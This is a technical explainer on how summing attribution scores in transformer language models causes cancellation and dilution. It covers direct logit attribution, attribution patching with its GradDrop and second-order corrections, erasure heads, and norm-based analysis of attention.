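# Cancellation and dilution when attributions are summed over heads, layers, tokens or coordinates

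## How a prediction is divided into contributions and added up again

A transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, takes in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the text. The model computes the logits through a stack of layers, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Each layer has an attention block, whose attention heads carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a feed-forward block, often called an MLP, which works on each position separately. Attribution divides the credit for one output among these parts. An attribution score measures how much a part raised or lowered the chosen output, and is negative if the part lowered it.

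Even small models have too many parts for anyone to read the scores one by one, so researchers pool them into one number per layer, head or word of the prompt. This pooling can mislead in two ways. Cancellation occurs when scores of opposite sign offset each other, making the total smaller than the activity behind it. Dilution occurs when a few strong scores are pooled with many weak or noisy ones and become hard to see. Both are properties of addition in general, and they matter here because so much of a transformer's computation is addition.

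### The residual stream as a sum

At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned for that token in training. Each attention head and each feed-forward block reads the stream and adds a vector of its own to it. At any depth, then, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have written, which is how Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write one layer's step compactly:

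$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's feed-forward block, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head $j$ in that layer.

The sum over heads is exact. The original account of the transformer obscures this sum by stacking the heads' results into one long vector and multiplying it by a single large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head, so that each head adds its own vector, and the result is identical. Each head's vector can be divided further by source token. The head computes a "value" vector for every position it can attend to, weights these vectors by its attention (the weights are positive and add up to 1), sums them, and multiplies the sum by its output block. These steps are linear in the value vectors, so each source token contributes a separate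 term to the head's vector.

To get the logit of a token $y$, the model takes the dot product of the final stream with a vector $w_y$ that it stores for $y$. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, leave normalization aside and expand the logit all the way down:

$$z_y = w_y\cdot h_0 + \sum_\ell w_y\cdot m_\ell + \sum_\ell\sum_j\sum_t \alpha_{\ell j t}\,\big(w_y\cdot W_{\ell j}\,v_{\ell j t}\big)$$

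In the last term, $\alpha_{\ell j t}$ is the attention weight that head $j$ of layer $\ell$ gives to token $t$, $v_{\ell j t}$ is the value vector at that token, and $W_{\ell j}$ is the head's output block. Attention weights are never negative, so any negative value in that term comes from the dot product, which means the head has copied something that points away from $y$.

Every dot product is also a sum over coordinates, the individual entries of a vector. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model widely used in interpretability research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each and a residual stream of 768 coordinates. For a 15-token prompt, one logit therefore has 12 × 12 × 15 × 768, or about 1.66 million, signed contributions from attention alone. The architecture defines the layers, heads and positions, but coordinates are a less reliable unit because rotating the axes changes every coordinate's score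 without changing the sum.

Analysts can also choose their own division. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the residual stream into arbitrary additive pieces, such as by input token, head, neuron or subspace. It carries these pieces through the remaining layers while holding attention weights and neuron activations at their values from the real run. The pieces' contributions add up to the same logit whichever split the analyst chooses, but the list of contributions depends on that choice.

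### Two scores, both of them dot products

Direct logit attribution reads a component's share straight off the expansion. One complication is the normalization that the model applies to the stream just before the logits: it subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$ and rescales each coordinate with learned weights. The subtraction and the learned weights fold into the neighbouring matrices. The division by $\sigma$ does not, because $\sigma$ depends on all components together. The usual remedy, which *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes as standard practice, is to treat $\sigma$ as a constant, fixed at its value in the actual run. The result of the run stays the same and the operation becomes linear. For a component with output $c$:

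$$\mathrm{DLA}_y(c) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,w_y\cdot c = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_i w_{y,i}\,c_i$$

The score of a single head on a single prompt is already a sum of signed products, 768 of them in GPT-2 small, so a chart of head scores shows pooled data.

Freezing $\sigma$ can make a head's share differ from its true direct effect on the logit. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared direct logit attribution with the true direct effect, measured by subtracting a head's output from the final stream and renormalizing the rest. Over all heads of GPT-2 small and 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the two differed on average by 49% of the typical size of the direct effect (95% interval: 30% to 66%). In a copy of the model fine-tuned to run without normalization, the difference was zero. The shares add up to the logit, apart from a constant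 bias term, but a head's share is only a rough estimate of how much the logit would change if that head's direct contribution were removed.

A component can also receive a large share of the credit without being specific to the task under study. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traces credit backward from the logit and finds that first-layer components behave like a constant offset, collecting a lot of credit on every prompt, whether or not it contains the task.

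A single logit is also awkward to explain. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so logits have no absolute scale, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) points out. A head that raises every logit by 2 therefore has no effect on the prediction. The common fix is to explain the logit difference, which is the score of the correct token minus the score of a chosen wrong one. In the formula, this means replacing $w_y$ with the difference of two such vectors. Chen and colleagues subtract the average vector of the whole vocabulary instead, which also cancels any shift shared by all logits but doesn't require choosing a wrong token.

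Analysts use the logit difference deliberately to cancel contributions that favour both answers equally. In an example from Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, John and Mary go to the store, John gives the bag to somebody, and GPT-2 small should predict "Mary". Parts of the model that only detect that a name comes next favour both names equally, so their contributions cancel when John's logit is subtracted from Mary's. The subtraction does not remove a fixed bias toward "John", the more common word. This bias is about 1 logit, compared with a whole difference of about 3, and Nanda removes it by averaging over pairs of prompts in which the names are swapped.

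Contributions that add up in logits do not add up in probability, because softmax is not linear. *IG-Lens* (2026) divides a prediction by layer into contributions that do add up in probability. It integrates gradients along the path from each layer's state to the next, and includes normalization and softmax in the calculation.

Direct logit attribution measures only what a component writes straight to the output, not its effects through later layers. Activation patching measures both. The analyst runs the model on a "corrupted" prompt (Mary gives the bag, so the answer is John), replaces one activation with its value from the "clean" prompt, and measures how far the output moves toward the clean answer. Each replacement needs a separate run, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind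 model.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once, from two forward runs and one backward run. It assumes that the output metric $M$ responds to each activation $a$ along a straight line whose slope is the gradient on the corrupted prompt:

$$\mathrm{AP}(a) = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})\cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\Big|_{\text{corr}} = \sum_i (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})_i\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}\Big|_{\text{corr}}$$

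Kramár and colleagues use the same form of equation in the opposite direction, starting from the clean prompt and putting in the corrupted value. Nanda estimates that the linear approximation reduces computation about 30,000-fold when applied to every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. The approximation is inaccurate in some known circumstances, so its users mostly use the estimate to decide what to patch directly.

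This estimate is also a dot product. Nanda's code multiplies two arrays entry by entry and then sums the products, so any cancellation among coordinates happens before the score is displayed. The estimates also add up over larger units. A layer's attention score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. Nanda warns that this holds only within one layer. A change in layer 7 also alters what layer 8 computes, so adding the scores of heads in both layers counts part of the effect twice. Direct logit attribution does not have this limit because it leaves out the indirect paths.

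### Ways of adding up

Suppose a unit, such as a head, has parts with scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and we want one score for the whole unit. Below, we apply the usual rules for combining these scores to two invented units with four parts each. Unit A has scores of +3.0, −2.8, +0.1 and −0.1. Unit B has scores of +0.3, +0.2, +0.3 and +0.2.

| Rule | Formula | Suitable question | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
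| Signed sum | $\sum x_i$ | How far did the unit as a whole move the output? | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Mean | $\frac1n\sum x_i$ | How far does a part move it on average? | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Sum of absolute values | $\sum \lvert x_i\rvert$ | How much pushing went on, in either direction? | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Maximum | $\max \lvert x_i\rvert$ | Does any single part push hard? | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| L2 norm | $\sqrt{\sum x_i^2}$ | How much pushing went on, with extra weight on strong parts? | 4.1 | 0.5 |

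Signed sum and mean put B first. The other three put A first, by a wide margin. No rule here is in error.

Which sum to use depends on the analyst's purpose, and the signed sum is right for V-Steer, a method by Zeng and colleagues for models that obey a user's instruction where it conflicts with the operator's system prompt. For each head, they add up the contributions of the system instruction's tokens to the first word of the reply, do the same for the user's conflicting instruction, and select the heads in which the user's total is larger by some margin. In those heads, they scale up all the system instruction's value vectors and scale down all the user's. A head's output is linear in its value vectors, so multiplying all of a span's value vectors by 1.5 multiplies the span's direct contribution by 1.5, even if some of its tokens offset others. On Llama-3.1-8B, in the simplest version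 of the test, V-Steer raised the share of replies that followed the system instruction from 6.8% to 83.5%.

The mean gives the same ranking as the sum when all groups have the same number of members. Todd and colleagues average each head's causal effect over many prompts and tasks, which suits their search for heads that carry the identity of the task in general. Averaging would be a bad way to find heads that specialize in particular tasks, because a head that matters to one task in forty keeps only a fortieth of its effect.

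Absolute values prevent cancellation only at the level where the analyst takes them. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect over prompt pairs. When they estimate it by attribution patching, they move the absolute value inside the average, so a component that helps on some prompts and hurts on others doesn't get a score near zero. The dot product within each prompt is still signed, however, so coordinates can still cancel each other. A reader who sees "absolute attribution" in a method section therefore has to check at which step the absolute value is taken.

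The choice of norm can depend on what comes next in the network. To measure how strongly one component feeds another, Chen and colleagues use the L2 norm when the receiver is a feed-forward block, since large inputs of either sign matter there. When the receiver is an attention head, they use the standard deviation over source positions, because a shift common to all positions does not change the softmax inside attention. The norm of a list of scores is also different from the norm of the vector that a component writes, which can be large even when the vector is irrelevant to the token in question.

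### Cancellation

A measure of how much a signed sum hides is the retained share, the absolute value of the summed scores divided by the sum of their absolute values:

$$R = \frac{\left|\sum_i x_i\right|}{\sum_i |x_i|}$$

This ratio is 1 when all parts have the same sign and 0 when they cancel completely. It is 1 for unit B and 0.2/6.0, or about 0.033, for unit A.

Unit A as a whole added 0.2 to the logit on this prompt, and a finer breakdown doesn't change that total. But it would be a mistake to call the unit inactive. If the prompt changes slightly so that the part worth −2.8 drops to zero while the other parts stay the same, the logit difference rises by 2.8, which multiplies the odds of the correct token over the wrong one by about 16. The same change to the largest part of unit B could multiply the odds by at most 1.35. Unit A is the safer one to delete when pruning the model, at least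 on prompts like this one, but it is also the first place to look for where the computation happens.

Low retained shares also make percentages hard to interpret. Unit A's parts are +1,500%, −1,400%, +50% and −50% of its net effect, although they add up to 100%. Methods that pass credit backward in proportion to such fractions produce extremely large values when the denominator approaches zero. Chen and colleagues therefore set a floor on the denominator, but the total then no longer matches exactly.

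Retained share has a weakness of its own, which is that it depends on the cut. Pair unit A's parts as (+3.0, −2.8) and (+0.1, −0.1), and the pairs score 0.2 and 0. At the level of pairs the retained share is a perfect 1. In general, if the parts fall into groups with subtotals $S_g$, the overall share is a product:

$$R = \frac{\left|\sum_g S_g\right|}{\sum_g |S_g|}\times\frac{\sum_g |S_g|}{\sum_i |x_i|}$$

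The left factor is the cancellation between groups, and the right factor is the cancellation within them. A chart of head scores shows only the left factor. Even when all the head scores have the same sign, contributions from source tokens or coordinates within the heads can cancel to any degree without the chart showing it.

It is just as easy to make the reverse error and mistake an artefact of the split for hidden activity. Dividing contributions more finely never lowers the sum of their absolute values and usually raises it. An analyst could write a contribution of +1 as +101 and −100, and the sum of absolute values would rise from 1 to 201 only because of the split. Experimenters can test whether two opposing parts are really separate by checking whether either ever occurs without the other and how removing one changes the output.

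### Dilution

Cancellation needs strong scores of both signs, but dilution can happen with only one strong score in the pool. Suppose that in a prompt of 100 tokens, one position has a score of 5 and the other 99 have scores that are pure noise with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The strong score stands out when the positions are read separately, because the largest of the 99 noise values is typically around 2.7 in size. When all 100 scores are summed, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{99}$, just under 10. The signal of 5 is about half of that, so nobody could tell from a single total whether the strong position was there.

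Taking the mean does not help, because it divides both signal and noise by 100. Absolute values prevent cancellation but help very little here, because the noise then contributes about 79 to the total, give or take 6, and the strong position adds 5. Squaring does somewhat better, because the strong position adds 25 to noise that totals about 99, with a spread of 14. Taking the maximum suits this case best.

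Averaging over more prompts also makes the signal easier to detect. If the noise is independent across prompts, averaging the totals of 16 such prompts raises the signal from half a standard deviation to two, whereas reading the contributions by position would have needed only one prompt.

Dividing a prediction more finely does not always make effects easier to find. Suppose each of 768 coordinates is shifted toward the correct token by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to detect in any single coordinate. The shifts sum to 76.8 against noise of 27.7, or nearly three standard deviations, while the largest single score will be some noise value above 3. Sums are good at finding weak effects spread over many units, whereas maxima are good at finding strong effects in a few units and get worse as the number of candidates grows. Among the 1.66 million attention terms in the GPT-2 example,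 independent noise alone would produce a largest score of about 5 standard deviations, as large as the "signal" of the 100-token prompt.

### How much cancellation chance produces

Suppose the scores are $n$ independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. A single score has an expected absolute value of $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the absolute sum is about $n s\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The signed sum is normal too, with standard deviation $s\sqrt n$, and its expected absolute value is $s\sqrt n\,\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Dividing one by the other gives

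$$R \approx \frac{\sqrt n}{n} = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

The baseline is 0.29 for the 12 heads of one layer, 0.083 for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, and 0.036 for 768 coordinates. In the last case, more than 96% of the absolute total disappears even though no coordinate systematically opposes another. So if a paper reports that a dot product over hundreds of coordinates retains only a few per cent, random numbers would give a similar result. Individual draws also vary widely around the baseline. With 768 terms, one in twenty is above 0.09 and one in twenty is below 0.003. Departures above the baseline are often the informative ones. The 768 leaning coordinates from the previous example would retain about 0.12, more than three times the baseline, and the excess indicates a consistent push.

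Real scores are rarely normal or independent. If a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, the effective number of terms falls and the baseline rises. With 50 effective terms, it is 0.14. A more robust comparison keeps the observed sizes and flips the signs at random. The expected share is then roughly 0.8 times the L2 norm of the scores divided by the sum of their absolute values, which reduces to $1/\sqrt n$ for normal scores.

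The same test can be applied to unit A, whose four parts have sizes 3.0, 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Of the 16 possible combinations of sign, 6 give a total of 0.2 or less in absolute value. A retained share of 0.033 on one prompt is therefore no evidence that the two large parts have learned to oppose each other. Opposite signs on each of ten unrelated prompts would be evidence, because random signs would produce that result only about once in a thousand tries.

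## Layers that erase what earlier layers wrote

Elhage and colleagues suggested that some parts of a transformer might delete information from the residual stream once later layers have used it, because all components write into the same limited space. In 2023, researchers found an example in GELU-4L, a small four-layer transformer. Across many prompts, a head in the first layer writes a vector into the stream, where it stays through the second layer, and six heads in the third layer then cancel most of it by writing with the opposite sign.

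### One early head and six erasers

The researchers followed the early head's vector $b$ through the model by projecting the stream $a$ at each depth onto it:

$$\text{projection ratio} = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means the stream contains the vector at full strength, and 0 means nothing is left in that direction. Over 300 training texts with 1,024 positions each, the median ratio was about 0 before the head wrote and about 1 afterwards. It stayed near 1 until the end of the second layer and dropped to about 0 after the attention block of the third. The researchers then projected each later head's output onto the same vector. Six heads in the third layer had negative ratios, with a median sum of −0.903, so together they typically removed about nine tenths of what the early head had written.

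A negative ratio doesn't prove that these heads respond to the early head, since they might write the same vector whatever the early head outputs. To check, the researchers subtracted the early head's output from the value inputs of the third layer's heads and left it in place everywhere else, and the erasing mostly stopped. The six heads therefore read the early head's output and write a negative copy of it.

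Direct logit attribution doesn't capture this dependence, because it scores each component's output as if the others were fixed. To show how misleading this can be, the researchers adversarially picked four answer tokens and built prompts on which the model ranks those tokens first. One prompt ends "either on the top or on the", and the model ranks "bottom" above "top" by 1.07 logits. Another is "I went to university at Michigan", where "State" leads "University" by 1.89 logits. The early head gets a sizeable direct score on all four prompts.

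The researchers then replaced the early head's input with unrelated text of the same length, and its score hardly changed, while the scores of the highest-scoring heads on these prompts changed a lot. The early head seems to carry information about token position, although its function isn't fully clear. Because its score for "bottom" hardly depends on what the text says, it can't explain why the model chose "bottom" here.

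Hand-picked prompts show only that the error is possible. On about 30,000 positions from ordinary training text, the researchers compared the early head's direct score with the summed score of the six heads that erase its output, measuring both on the logit difference between the model's top two predictions. The correlation was weak, at −0.159, where perfect erasure would give −1. The six heads also do other things, so the researchers next scored only the part of their output that came from reading the early head's vector, and the correlation strengthened to −0.716.

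### The total is right and the shares mislead

An invented example with a logit difference of 1.2 shows what goes wrong. It ignores normalization and assumes that the erasers only write −0.9 times the early head's vector.

| Part | Direct share | Change in the logit difference after removing the part |
|---|---|---|
| Early head | +2.0 | −0.2 |
| Six erasers | −1.8 | +1.8 |
| Everything else | +1.0 | −1.0 |
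| Total | +1.2 | |

The shares add up to the correct total, but removing the early head also removes the erasers' −1.8, so the difference falls by only 0.2, a tenth of the head's share. In general, if a component's direct share is $d$ and later layers write back $-k$ times its vector, removing the component lowers the difference by $(1-k)\,d$.

A bar chart by layer would give the first layer +2.0, and a reader would naturally take it for the main source of the prediction. Pooling the early head with its erasers gives a single unit with a score of +0.2, which is exactly the drop in logit difference that removal causes. The pooled score is therefore better for predicting the effect of removal. The head's separate score of 2.0 correctly measures how far the logit difference would fall if someone took the head's vector out of the final stream after the erasers had acted.

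### Direct and indirect effects in a gradient

Activation patching gets the early head right, because the total effect that it measures includes the indirect effect through later layers:

$$I = I^{\text{direct}} + I^{\text{indirect}}$$

The early head's total effect is 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2. Attribution patching estimates this total from a gradient, which adds up the slopes of all the paths from the component to the output. Kramár and colleagues found that this estimate can fail badly when the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. The indirect effect passes through attention and activation functions, which a straight line often fits poorly. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, it becomes −1.98, and the estimated total shrinks to 0.02, a tenth of the true value. Understating it by 10% gives a total of 0.38, just under twice the true value.

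An underestimate does more harm than an overestimate. Analysts soon discover an overestimate when they patch the components on their shortlist, but a component wrongly estimated near zero never reaches the shortlist. Kramár and colleagues call this a false negative.

Attribution patching makes a different error from direct logit attribution. The 2.0 and −1.8 do cancel in the model, so even a perfect estimate would be only 0.2, but attribution patching loses the remaining 0.2 as well.

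### GradDrop

Kramár and colleagues' remedy for this failure, GradDrop, disrupts the cancellation by cutting one layer at a time out of the backward pass. It is one of two changes that turn attribution patching into their method AtP\*. The other recomputes the attention weights exactly, because the softmax can be so flat at the starting point that its gradient reveals almost nothing. GradDrop has four steps:

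1. Run the model on both prompts and store the change that patching would make to each component's activation.
2. Pick a layer $\ell$ and run the backward pass with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero. All paths through $\ell$ drop out, while the other paths keep their slopes.
3. Multiply the stored changes by this gradient to get an estimate $\hat I_\ell(n)$ for each component $n$.
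4. Do the same for all $L$ layers and combine the absolute values:

$$\hat c(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_\ell(n)\big|$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because cutting a component's own layer also cuts its direct path. The final score is the average of these values over a set of prompt pairs.

The early head discussed above has an estimated direct effect of 2.00 and an estimated indirect effect of −1.98, all of it through the third of four layers. Cutting each layer in turn gives 0, 0.02, 2.00 and 0.02. These sum to 2.04, and dividing by three gives a GradDrop score of 0.68. That score puts the head back on the shortlist, although it is neither the head's total effect nor its direct effect. GradDrop only ranks components, so finding the head's actual effect of 0.2 still requires patching it.

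GradDrop introduces dilution because it averages over layers, and only one cut in the example is informative. In a model with 36 layers, the same head's score would be (2.00 + 34 × 0.02)/35, or about 0.08. That is nearly four times the plain estimate but less than half the true effect. Taking the maximum over layers would avoid the dilution but would probably produce more false alarms.

Kramár and colleagues tested the method on the open model Pythia-12B. The prompt gave the city Barcelona and asked for the country, and the replacement activations came from the same prompt about Beijing. For individual feed-forward neurons, GradDrop greatly improved the ranking of the worst false negatives. To find out whether cancellation had caused these errors, they divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. The most significant false negatives that GradDrop corrected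 had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect and 0 among all neurons, because neurons at earlier token positions have no direct path to the final prediction.

A ratio of 12.2 means that the indirect effect is 11 or 13 times the total, depending on the signs. If the estimate of the direct effect is accurate, an error of 8% or 9% in the indirect effect is enough to reduce the estimated total to zero. At a ratio of 5.35, the error would have to be between 16% and 23%. Both ratios fit the explanation well. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so direct and indirect effects can't have cancelled there. Two opposing indirect paths could have produced the same error, and GradDrop would separate those too, but the ratio provides no evidence of such paths. The test covers only a few neurons from one pair of prompts, so it makes the mechanism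 plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

Other results suggest that the problem is limited. For attention components on the same prompts, most of the improvement came from the softmax correction. GradDrop also helps less when analysts average over many prompt pairs, because the near-cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair. Since GradDrop needs up to one extra backward pass per layer, Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP\* for single prompt pairs and plain attribution patching for neurons over a set of prompts.

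The AtP\* paper also describes a check for effects that AtP\* still misses. The analyst patches random subsets of components and, for each component, compares the average result when the subset includes it with the average when it doesn't. This gives a statistical upper limit on undetected effects outside the shortlist.

### Correcting the estimate without separating the paths

If the trouble is that a straight line fits badly, another remedy is to use a curve. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the second term of the Taylor expansion to the gradient estimate:

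$$\hat I_{\text{corrected}} = g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the activation, $g$ is the gradient of the output metric and $H$ is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The computation needs only the product $H\delta$, not all of $H$, so it takes about three times as long as attribution patching.

The reliability score is the size of the second term divided by the size of the first, and a high score means the plain estimate may be far off. In the early-head example, if curvature accounts for the whole error, the second term adds 0.18 to the estimate of 0.02, so the score is 9. When paths nearly cancel, the first term is small, so the score tends to be high where erasure hides a component, even though the method never measures the paths separately.

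Zhang and Wang suggest screening all components with attribution patching and correcting only those with a reliability score of 0.3 or more. The results for three small open models were as follows:

| Model | Components flagged | Reduction in median error |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.9% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.0% | 30.1% |

These reductions are modest partly because the median reflects a typical component, and most components received no correction. When Zhang and Wang corrected every attention head, the error fell by 72% in Pythia-410M and by about 90% in the other two models. The selective method does better on the most important components. In GPT-2 small, with a threshold of 0.1, it achieved 97% of the full improvement on the five most important heads with 28% of the computation.

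The share of flagged components also depends heavily on the sample. In another sample of 3,600 head and neuron measurements from Pythia-410M, the threshold of 0.3 flagged 40%. It flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

The second-order correction only partly fixes attribution patching's estimate for head L4H11 of GPT-2 small. On the John-and-Mary task, activation patching gives this head an effect of 0.765 and ranks it 7th of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404, about half the true effect, and the rank to 12th, which is high enough for most shortlists.

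The correction can also overshoot when patching changes an activation by a large amount. On the same task in Pythia-410M, it raised the error for the five most important heads from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one brought the error down to 18%.

Zhang and Wang report that their method reduces error on the attention heads of Pythia-410M by 77%, compared with 34% for AtP\*. This is weak evidence that their method is better. They had to write their own version of AtP\*, and they describe its GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas the procedure of Kramár and colleagues works layer by layer. They also list AtP\* as using the same compute as plain attribution patching, although the original needs many more backward passes. Kramár and colleagues also designed AtP\* to rank components and made no claim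 about the accuracy of its effect sizes.

A newer correction, from October 2026, estimates the errors from measurements. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) sort a layer's neurons into eight groups by the size of their estimates and patch a small sample from each group. They add the median error of this sample to the estimate of every unmeasured neuron, and use the remaining measurements to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, 256 exact measurements per layer lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with a method that uses the same running time only to check the largest estimates.

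The gain comes from many errors on the same prompt having the same sign. Shifting all the estimates by the same amount does little for an erased component, because its error is unusually large for such a small estimate. The component is also left out of the group that gets an exact measurement because its estimate is near zero. A random sample of 64 neurons would include it with a probability of less than half a percent. Such misses can't have been common among the most important neurons in these tests, since both methods found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

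A second version of the method looks more suitable for erasure. If the gradient consistently overstates erasure for a given head, a few exact measurements will reveal the error. Adding the mean error to the gradient's estimates then corrects the head's estimated average effect on new prompts without further measurement. For attention heads in two Qwen models, this cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on prompts that ask for a fact.

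On the John-and-Mary task, however, the method raised the error by 52% in one of the two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues consider this consistent with selection bias, because they had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large. This choice also limits how much the method can help with erased heads. In the fact-recall tests, they measured only 13% to 18% of all heads and left the averages for the rest uncorrected. A head with an estimate near zero on every prompt would usually be among those left uncorrected.

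### Whether separate paths give a better account

Analysts who distrust the total could use the direct effect instead, which takes a single dot product. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) uses a similar measure on prompts in which one sentence of a long text contains the relevant fact and the model has to work out the answer from its meaning. The method, LOCOS, measures how far each head's output from that sentence points toward the answer token, and subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the surrounding text. Like direct logit attribution, it ignores what later layers do with a head's output. Gema and colleagues note that the assumption that later layers can be ignored is more accurate near the end of the model and could bias the method toward late layers.

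When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching instead, the two top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. A bias toward late layers can't fully explain the difference, since the top ten from activation patching were also in the upper layers. Still, when they disabled the 50 heads with the highest direct scores in Qwen3-8B by replacing their queries with average values, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling random heads never brought it below 0.358. They interpret this as evidence that the heads on the list matter as a group, and caution against assuming that each matters alone. Because the experiment measures the combined effect of 50 heads, it supports the choice of heads but doesn't confirm any single direct score.

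Kramár and colleagues use activation patching, which measures the total effect, as their standard. They question whether analysts need to look for components with large direct effects, because direct scores miss components that only prepare information for others. But they concede that patching assigns little importance to a component when later components compensate for its loss, which one could regard as another kind of false negative.

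In the invented example, removing the early head lowers the logit difference by 0.2 however finely that effect is divided, so separating the paths can't correct the total. The direct effect of 2.0 is what removing the head's vector would do if the erasers kept writing their negative copy of it, which never happens in an ordinary run of the model. Separating the paths would give a better account if it correctly predicted something that the total can't. For example, the head's total of 0.2 isn't enough to predict that disabling the six erasers would raise the logit difference from 1.2 to 3.0.

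Researchers ran a test of this kind on GELU-4L by hiding the early head's vector from the third layer's heads. The vector then stayed in the stream, as the account of writing and erasing predicts. Measuring total effects on the output could not have shown this. The result is good evidence that the two opposing scores belong to one mechanism and are not due to chance or an arbitrary split. But the researchers tracked only whether the vector remained, not how the model used it. If the head's role is to supply information to the second layer, that contribution appears in neither its direct score nor the score of its erasers, and finding it would require tracing the path through the second layer.

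## Attention, feed-forward blocks and normalization that offset each other

The early head in GELU-4L and its erasers are two layers apart. Opposing contributions can also occur within a single layer, where an attention block, a feed-forward block and normalization act in turn on the same vector. Some of the first measurements of this came from researchers who had stopped trusting attention weights to show which words a model draws on.

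### From attention weights to vector lengths

An attention weight gives the share of a head's attention that goes to a token, but leaves out how much the head copies from that token. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight on token $j$ and $f(x_j)$ is that token's value vector after the head's output block. Their norm-based analysis scores token $j$ by the length (L2 norm) of the whole term, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 scores 0.08, less than half the score of a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2.

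They applied this to BERT-base, a 2018 Google model that fills in masked words, using 992 sequences from Wikipedia. In 2019, Clark and colleagues found that BERT's heads give a large share of their attention to the separator, a marker that closes each passage in BERT's input format, but that changing these weights hardly affected the model's predictions. The separator contributes little when measured by length, because its vectors tend to be short where its weights are high. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This supports Clark and colleagues' guess that attending to the separator is a way for a head to do nothing.

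Kobayashi and colleagues tested attention weights and vector lengths against reference word alignments. They trained German-to-English transformers and matched each English word to the German word with the highest score. In the best layer, weights gave an alignment error rate of 29.8% and lengths gave 25.0%, compared with 28.4% and 21.0% for two dedicated alignment programs. The best layer also had the largest average length, so an analyst could have picked it without seeing the reference. But that rule works only for scores taken when the English word enters the model as input. For scores taken one step earlier, when the model produces the word, the layer with the largest lengths had an error rate of 83.0%, while the best layer had 41.4%. Lengths still had lower error rates than weights in both cases.

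### Adding the rest of the layer

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the measure to the whole attention block, which includes the residual connection (the path that carries a token's own vector past the attention heads) and the normalization that follows. They split each output vector into a part from the other tokens and a part from the token itself, and computed a mixing ratio:

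$$r = \frac{\lVert\text{part from other tokens}\rVert}{\lVert\text{part from other tokens}\rVert + \lVert\text{part from the token itself}\rVert}$$

The average ratio depends heavily on what the measure includes. RoBERTa is a later variant of BERT.

| Measure | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths, attention only | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with the residual connection assumed to count for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
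| Lengths, with the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Lengths, with the residual connection and normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

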